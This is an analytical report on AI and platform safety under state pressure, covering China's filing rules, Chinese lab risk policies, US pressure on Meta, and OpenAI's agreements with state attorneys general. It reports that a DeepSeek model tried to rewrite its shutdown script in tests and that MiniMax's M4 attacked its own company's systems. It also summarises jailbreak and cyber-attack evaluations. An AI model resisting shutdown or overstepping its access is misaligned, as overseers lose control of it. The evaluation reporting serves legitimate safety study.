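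Most items on the list are not political censorship. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the Chinese rules, also distinguishes internationally recognised risks from guidelines specific to China's tightly censored internet. But the rules give the political items extra weight. Providers need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the group that contains them and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, while the rules set no minimum for the rest.

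The questions that a model must answer have to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A lab therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics, which is harder than training it to avoid the subject.

The 31 risks in the 2025 standard do not include helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Instructions for making a weapon might count as terrorism or as a threat to national security, but providers don't have to test for them specifically. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had addressed such dangers in a February 2024 technical document with the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including systems that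 might deceive people or copy themselves, and to uses such as writing malware or making biological weapons. The 2025 standard is based on that document but omits this clause.

The pass marks are also reasonable for embarrassing answers, such as insults, but too low for catastrophic ones, such as help with making nerve agents. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden requests, so up to 5% can get through. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten versions would succeed about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to be weak on particular topics, so a patient attacker might do better or worse than this.

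CSET, in its introduction to the 2025 standard, doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models often. A draft standard would grade AI applications by risk, and China Briefing, which advises foreign investors, thinks this could lead to stricter filing or licensing for the riskiest ones. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of AI software is liable for damage only if it was at fault, but owes more care as its system becomes more autonomous.

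### What the labs promise about severe risks

Since filing hardly deals with the worst dangers, labs that want to address them have had to rely on voluntary commitments and non-binding frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close government links. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can and cannot do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that such promises came as Chinese models were reaching the frontier and concern about their risks was growing.

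Government documents have moved in the same direction. SESEC (2025), a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, lists a risk-based testing system among the aims of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi presented in 2023. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and its partners published in September 2025, goes further and lists both the loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. However, the Chinese state has recognised these risks only in a non-binding document, and the test that companies must pass does not cover them.

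The most detailed Chinese guidance comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025, sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that safeguards should be strengthened, and red lines, which mark dangers that no developer should accept. These thresholds resemble the capability thresholds of American labs.

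DeepSeek adopted red-line categories from the framework's second version in a 12-page risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek now approves each model separately for its own online service and for download, and compares the model's abilities with those of rival models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

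- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can release the weights under its normal procedure.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against the red lines, reduce the risks, test it with its outside filters removed and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** the model reaches the level of the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the critical thresholds.

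Testing without filters is sensible, because the filters on DeepSeek's website do not apply to a downloaded model. The comparison with rivals is a weaker part of the policy. If another company releases a dangerous open model, DeepSeek can release a slightly less capable one under the normal procedure, no matter how dangerous DeepSeek's own model is. If several labs reason this way, a single careless release lowers the standard for all of them, even if each later model adds little risk once the first is available. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

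Other labs have announced precautions for particular models. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. M4, a model from the start-up MiniMax, broke published cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own systems during testing. In December MiniMax left some of the model's abilities out of the public version, and it will offer them to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

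### What outsiders found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
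|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (lowest) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies in the index received failing grades, well below the American leaders, but so did Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. None of the three had published a full safety framework when the experts graded them, so DeepSeek's December policy would probably improve its grade. Alibaba fared better in the index for its practices than for its written policies. Both its model team and a separate security team work on safety, and it disclosed more than its peers about how its models might misbehave. Moonshot was not among the nine companies graded.

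The index relies heavily on public information, so it cannot easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. This is a particular problem for China, where labs give their assessments to the regulator but seldom publish them. Z.ai was the only one of the three to return the institute's questionnaire. The same caution applies to an article on Chinese AI in SecurityLab, a Russian security news site (2026), which reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of the others may have had a private assessment, though it probably covered the 31 listed risks and not weapons.

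China's own public testing has the same gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since 2024 with categories such as "appeal for power". But according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, a May 2025 update included results only for hallucination, or how often models invent facts. All 15 models in the results did so more than 10% of the time. CAICT launched a new round in 2026 that includes tests of how autonomously AI writes code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

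According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found in late November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone running the downloaded model would not have those filters. The tests were artificial, so they cannot establish how often this would happen in ordinary use.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open model of June 2026. The American testers gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added tricks designed to defeat refusals. It never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks took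 control of it when it worked as an agent. Z.ai published no results on its safeguards.

The contrast between refused questions and completed exploits fits the Chinese filing test, which checks a model's answers to questions but not its actions over a long task. It does not prove that filing caused the weakness. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use online, but tested the American models with their public filters on. The results fairly represent what a malicious user gets from an open model, but they may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service.

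In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The overall estimate of its cyber ability is rough because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

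These results suggest that Chinese models' weaker abilities have limited their danger more than their safeguards have. That protection is temporary. UK AISI judged that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an American model released four months earlier, and Z.ai released a stronger successor two months later.

### Whether state control brings safety quickly

China's leaders present safety and development as goals the state can pursue together. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called for open-source AI and said countries should "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing is serious about both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Ma Jingjing's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), an article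 in the state-run Global Times, cites MiniMax and DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese companies take responsibility for safety. Some foreign evidence also supports the argument for state control. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, which implies that regulation raised their standards.

The Chinese state can act quickly once it has decided what it wants. It brought filing requirements into force within nine months of ChatGPT's release and undid a $2 billion acquisition within a year. It has hardly used this power to address severe risks. No public order required Z.ai to delay releasing its weights or DeepSeek to write its policy.

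Officials may still have influenced both. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought new rules on open models might be imminent. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) says that Beijing was weighing limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models while Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly that security comes from openness. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 about a month later. Wu's defence of regulatory threats would predict this kind of early precaution.

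But the models had also become much better at hacking, which had already led American labs to restrict some of their own models. Concordia's shutdown test came only a week before DeepSeek's policy, which must have taken longer than that to write, so the test does not explain the policy. Labs also have a commercial motive to withhold their best weights, because they can then sell access to them. Fear of regulation probably contributed, but the evidence does not show how much.

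### Political content and national competition

The opposing claim is that state control directs labs towards the state's top priority, which is not catastrophic risk. A lab that leaves existential safety entirely to government guidance, which the AI Safety Index panel called "complete passivity", has no plan for dangers the government does not ask about.

The filing rules support this claim fairly well. They require a lab to prepare acceptable answers about party history but do not require it to check whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. In 2025 CAISI listed both censorship and security shortcomings as risks of DeepSeek's models. The grades in the index follow a similar pattern, though three companies are too few to prove much. All three Chinese labs got better grades for current harms, which are partly based on how models answer harmful questions, than for risk assessment,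 which all three failed.

Nobody has shown that political work crowds out safety work, and a lab can use the same staff and classifiers for both. Some labs free of Chinese censorship, including xAI and Mistral, did no better on safety.

The evidence on national competition is stronger. Officials imposed travel limits, reversed the Manus sale and discouraged the use of Nvidia's chips to keep people, technology and demand in China. MiniMax's plan for M4 also combines safety with national advantage by withholding dangerous abilities from the public but offering them to selected Chinese institutions. This reduces the risk of misuse by the public but leaves open how those institutions will use the abilities.

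In cases involving people and ownership, the state used summonses, exit bans, passport rules and a formal order to seek control over technology and talent. No safety measure changed, but Manus and Meta separated unwillingly in August 2026, and Manus has remained independent since.

Chinese AI labs must file with the state and get approval before launch, which requires them to control content as well as provide ordinary consumer protection. They comply because they cannot serve the Chinese public otherwise. They would have filtered pornography and racial abuse anyway, as companies elsewhere do, but little of the other content the state restricts. The state has never eased this pressure, so there is no way to tell which controls the labs would keep without it.

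On severe risks, the labs faced at most the prospect of new rules, and officials made no specific public demand. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights in August, and DeepSeek and MiniMax acted in December. All three might well have acted without state pressure, and their steps are too recent to count as lasting. DeepSeek's policy will face a serious test the first time the company builds an L3 model after a rival has released a similar one for public download.

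## US political pressure on social media platforms

The First Amendment forbids the US government to suppress lawful speech, so American officials cannot make a company submit its political content to a regulator before launch, as Chinese officials can. They can still pressure companies through letters, phone calls and threats. Social media platforms have faced this pressure for longer than AI labs have. Officials under President Biden wanted platforms to remove more posts, while President Trump wanted them to remove fewer, so the platforms offer a rare chance to see what happens to a company's rules when the pressure changes direction.

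Rules against false health claims are partly safety measures and partly content control. A false cure can kill someone, but Facebook's rules once also banned a theory about the origin of COVID-19 that may well be true.

### What officials asked for under Biden

Much of the evidence of this pressure comes from a lawsuit that Missouri and Louisiana filed in 2022 and that five social media users later joined. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the White House, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) talked to platforms about COVID-19. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to the AI testing body CAISI) talked to them about elections. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms of a possible Russian operation to leak hacked documents, and some companies then banned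 hacked material.

Vecchione (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, notes in *A Consent Decree for Freedom of Speech* that even the plaintiffs' complaint traced much of the pressure on social media platforms to Trump's first term, though it alleged a huge increase under Biden.

The White House pressed Facebook hardest. This table follows Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which goes into more detail than the majority opinion.

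| 2021 | What officials did | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Told Facebook they were "considering our options on what to do about it" | Promised to remove groups and accounts that heavily promoted sensational content about vaccine risks |
| April | Asked why a Tucker Carlson video doubting a vaccine was still up | Refused to remove it, but showed it to fewer people |
| May | Mentioned Biden's support for antitrust enforcement while calling on platforms to do more | Reduced the reach of users who repeatedly shared false claims |
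| July | Demanded "much more" aggressive action; Biden said platforms were "killing people" | Told the press it had already removed more than 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation |

Facebook made some concessions within weeks of a demand, so the pressure probably had an effect. But Facebook had been removing false vaccine claims since 2018 and false COVID-19 cures since January 2020, and it sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule.

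The justices also disagreed about the order of events. According to the majority, Facebook expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials had contacted the company. According to a congressional report quoted in the dissent, Facebook decided that month to remove posts about a laboratory leak after "tense conversations with the new Administration". If these are the same change, one account has the dates wrong. A Facebook executive also attributed the removals to pressure from "the administration and others". Facebook dropped the laboratory-leak rule in May 2021, while White House pressure was still growing.

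Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote in a letter to the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee on 26 August 2024 that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months to take down COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) reports that he also accepted that the decisions to remove content were Meta's own. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action in a deadly pandemic and left companies to make independent choices, according to AP's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* (2024).

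### When persuasion becomes coercion

American law lets officials try to persuade a company, but not threaten it into silencing someone else. The rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that had blacklisted publications. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because the company that received its notices reasonably understood them as threats.

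In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a much more powerful official. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices agreed unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, since an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Courts ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's authority, what the official communicated and how the company reacted.

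Under this test, a White House aide's angry email is harder to call a threat than Vullo's alleged deal, because the aide cannot fine Facebook and named no penalty. Talk of antitrust enforcement makes the email look more like a threat. The NRA's victory did it little practical good, since the appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, according to references in an online encyclopedia article on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

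In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, so it did not decide whether Biden's officials had violated the First Amendment. Past censorship was not enough for standing because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, a court order governing the officials' future behaviour. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of at least one of the officials they were suing.

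To use past restrictions as evidence, the plaintiffs had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. Most of their claims lacked at least one of these elements. Three doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but cited White House messages to Facebook. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun to restrict her posts before nearly all of the government contacts at issue. Those contacts had also become much less frequent by the time she sued in 2022.

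An injunction might not have helped the plaintiffs either, because the platforms could still have kept their rules. Alito thought Hines had shown enough to sue, and warned that officials would learn that a coercive campaign "may get by" if it is sophisticated enough.

A lab that officials threaten can sue in its own name because it is the direct target. Anthropic did so and won a First Amendment ruling in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a user who suspects that officials caused a change in a chatbot's answers would have the same difficulty establishing standing as the *Murthy* plaintiffs.

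### How the Missouri case ended

The case went back to Louisiana. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government agreed with the plaintiffs who were suing it. Two plaintiffs had left the case to join the government, including Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the National Institutes of Health. Judge Terry Doughty approved a settlement on 25 March 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

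The *Consent Decree* that settled the case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana forbids the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening five platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency breaks it, the judge can do little more than order the agency to withdraw its statement. The decree does not bind the White House, whose emails were central to the case, or the regulators that have since pressed platforms to remove less. It also covers only threats meant to get speech taken down, so an official would not breach it by threatening a platform for refusing to carry a post.

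The consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden* has a tiny direct effect. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* is closer to the truth about this than the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, which describes the decree as the end of an assault on free speech. Techdirt points out that the plaintiffs had lost at the Supreme Court because they lacked evidence linking officials to the censorship. The decree may still be useful as an example, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes a Washington Post editorial that predicts future litigants will cite it against the government.

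### Threats from the other side

Trump threatened Zuckerberg personally. Zuckerberg and his wife gave $400 million to local election offices during the 2020 election, and many Republicans believed the money helped Democrats. In July 2024 Trump promised long prison sentences for people who committed election fraud and added, "ZUCKERBUCKS, be careful!" In a book published that September, he wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in the coming election.

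Zuckerberg sent his letter about the Biden administration between those two threats, and he also used it to promise not to repeat the election donations. He may have described Biden's officials accurately, but by then he had a strong reason to please their opponents. According to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter*, he wrote that Meta should not compromise its standards under pressure from any administration "in either direction".

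Trump won the election in November. A few weeks before Meta changed its rules, Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Communications Commission, accused the company of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and said the government might review its moderation (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and let users add corrective notes instead. Meta would also lift restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and show people more political content. Its automatic filters, which had searched for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on the rest. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked him that day whether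 Zuckerberg was responding to his threats.

Three platforms then paid to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Meta agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, X about $10 million in February and YouTube $24.5 million in September. A judge had dismissed the case against Twitter, now X, in 2022, so the companies probably settled for some reason other than expecting to lose in court. None of the settlements required a platform to change its moderation rules.

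In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship, and invited users who thought a platform had silenced them to describe their experiences. Meta had already made its announcement by then, so the inquiry does not explain it, but it gave other platforms a reason to follow Meta. The announcement did not give Meta general immunity, since the FTC still took its antitrust case against the company to trial that April, and Meta had to win it in court.

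### What Meta's figures can show

Meta justified the change by citing the number of mistakes it was making. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

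A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement stays the same, as Social Media Today points out. The 75% reduction in mistakes therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgement. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide error rate of about 10%. If the American rate was similar and had been 20% before the change, better accuracy would have halved the mistakes, and removals would also have had to fall by half to produce the 75% reduction. If the rate was already 10%, the whole reduction came from removing less.

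Meta also publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content. For bullying on Facebook, it rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. It rose much more for violent and graphic content.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
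| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the figures are comparable, people were seeing about three times as much of this content as before the change. They may not be comparable, because in 2025 Meta changed how its reviewers label samples, and it planned to use AI in the measurement from 2026. The best evidence that the new policy did some harm is the small rise in early 2025, which Meta partly attributed to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

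SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that even small increases may hide larger ones because Meta now detects less. This is only partly convincing, since Meta estimates prevalence by sampling what people view, not by counting what its filters catch. But the estimates include only content that breaks the current rules, so they leave out an insult about immigrants that Meta banned in 2024 and allowed in 2025, no matter how many people see it.

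An average over billions of views can also hide changes that affect a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside report on comments aimed at American lawmakers. After Meta reduced moderation, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and threats against Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. Angrier politics could account for some of these increases.

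Meta kept searching automatically for the worst material and hiding bullying from teenagers. It reported more than 1.7 million cases of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the fourth. More reports can mean more abuse or better detection, but they suggest that Meta was still looking for such cases.

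### Whether Meta wanted the change anyway

Zuckerberg presented the new rules as a return to his own beliefs, and some evidence supports this. He had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019. In 2021, a Facebook executive told the White House that removing a vaccine meme would intrude on traditional boundaries of free expression. Meta's moderation mistakes were also real. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group with no obvious reason to flatter Trump, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many kinds of errors.

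The timing makes it hard to believe that Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program on principle alone. He controlled Meta throughout the years when it built the program he now criticised. He announced its end two months after the election and 13 days before Trump took office, and called the election a "cultural tipping point". He also said Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship, so he had something to gain from the new president. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described the company as repositioning itself for the new presidency. Zuckerberg probably preferred looser rules already, and the election made them safe and profitable to adopt.

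Presidential pressure only partly explains the changes in Meta's safety rules. Its fact-checking program dated from 2016 and was, by Zuckerberg's account, a response to criticism in the press. Meta stopped applying its COVID-19 misinformation rules in the United States in 2023, while Biden was still president but after the official emergency had ended. In 2025, it dropped a broader set of precautions that it had built up under pressure from journalists, advertisers and politicians, and that Zuckerberg had never much liked. It kept its precautions against severe and illegal harm, where it still faced legal and commercial risks.

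An AI lab's safety measures may be vulnerable in the same way. A lab is likely to drop a test it runs mainly to satisfy officials once those officials leave office, but is more likely to keep one that also protects its customers or helps it avoid lawsuits. The comparison is loose because platforms mostly moderate what their users write, whereas labs control what their own products can do.

### From posts to chatbot answers

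In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Bailey's office had also represented Missouri in its suit over federal pressure on platforms, and his demands were similar to the pressure that suit sought to stop. Nobody has publicly traced a change at any of the four companies to his letters.

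Two weeks later Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model's answers to factual questions should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works, and for a way to report bad answers.

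The order gives the government formal leverage over AI labs, but it covers only what the government buys, and a government has more freedom to set terms as a customer than as a regulator. The order's first principle could improve safety, since false answers can hurt people. The second is closer to content control, because officials decide which opinions count as ideology. A lab could build a separate version for the government, but selling everyone the same model is cheaper, so the order's terms could also affect the answers that people outside government get.

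The documented responses are modest. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in its own test, its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors, and Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November. Both companies had reasons to do this work without an order, since they sell to people of all political views. In April, three months before the order, Meta had announced that it was reducing political bias in its Llama models. In August it made Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, an adviser on AI bias to settle his lawsuit over false statements by its chatbot. None of these companies said that it had weakened a test for dangerous abilities.

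Before the order on AI purchases, the Biden and Trump administrations both relied mainly on informal pressure to influence content. Biden's officials used private emails, public criticism and hints at new laws or antitrust action to get platforms to remove false claims about vaccines and elections. Trump and his allies threatened Zuckerberg with prison and Meta with a review, and demanded that platforms stop removing conservative speech. They later asked AI companies for politically neutral answers.

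Facebook tightened its moderation rules during the spring of 2021 and, after being renamed Meta, loosened them in January 2025. Given how early the company began restricting false COVID-19 claims, it would probably have restricted many of them without White House pressure, but perhaps fewer and less strictly. It might also have cut back moderation without Trump's threats, though probably later and less extensively.

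The platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules for a short time after officials eased their pressure in 2022. Meta's looser approach was still in place in mid-2026, but Trump was still president, so no later administration could have pressed the company to reverse it.

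## State attorneys general and the restructuring of OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI made 20 written promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in return the two states agreed not to oppose a change in its corporate structure. Officials who pressed social media platforms rarely got promises in writing. Several of OpenAI's promises concern safety, and the terms are public, so outsiders can at least partly check whether the company has kept them.

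### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit company, which it controlled, to raise money. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and attorneys general enforce that rule, so the nonprofit could not simply hand the business to investors. California's law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, so California Attorney General Rob Bonta had a say in the restructuring. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings also had a say because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

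Although OpenAI did not need a licence from either attorney general, either could have asked a court to block the restructuring, and few investors want shares in a company whose structure a judge might undo. Fortune (2025) called Jennings's review a critical regulatory hurdle. OpenAI was vulnerable in much the same way as Ant, because officials could stop a large transaction that the company badly wanted.

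### From the first plan to the agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Critics petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to intervene. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing the company.

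OpenAI withdrew this plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation. In an announcement reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI admitted no fault, and in a letter to Bonta on 15 May it wrote that the petition's legal arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts (OpenAI, 2025).

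That September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. According to MLex (2025), they called the deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement. They were using their authority over a charity to question whether a product was safe for teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. The letter may have sped up their release, but publicity about the deaths gave OpenAI reason to act even without it.

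Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI in late October after investigating for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth $130 billion at the time.

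### The safety terms

This table follows the agreement with California, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares |
| Directors' duty | On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest |
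| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release |
| Committee chair | The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and may observe all of the corporation's board meetings |
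| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California; also in advance of any material change to the committee's authority |
| Meetings | Senior managers are available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year |
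| Remedies | A San Francisco court resolves disputes, and the attorney general keeps all existing legal rights |

Delaware's statement contains matching safety terms, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring.

The committee's main powers were not new. The nonprofit's board had granted them in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the power to halt a release as one that the committee "has and will continue to have". The attorneys general kept the committee within the nonprofit and made it harder for OpenAI to weaken it quietly. (Board committees also feature among the promises in the 2026 White House accord.)

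The rule on directors' duties is stricter than ordinary company law. If delaying a model would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors may not weigh that loss against a safety concern. But the mission is so broad that they could still defend a quick release as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

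The 21-day notice requirement covers changes to the company but not to its models. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell Bonta promptly if a model fails or escapes from a test, though OpenAI must give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. The memorandum also sets no fine for breaking its terms, so Bonta would have to go to court to enforce them. However, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent.

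### What the terms have done since

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked the 20 concessions. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially broken, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The remaining four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can verify, even when the terms are public.

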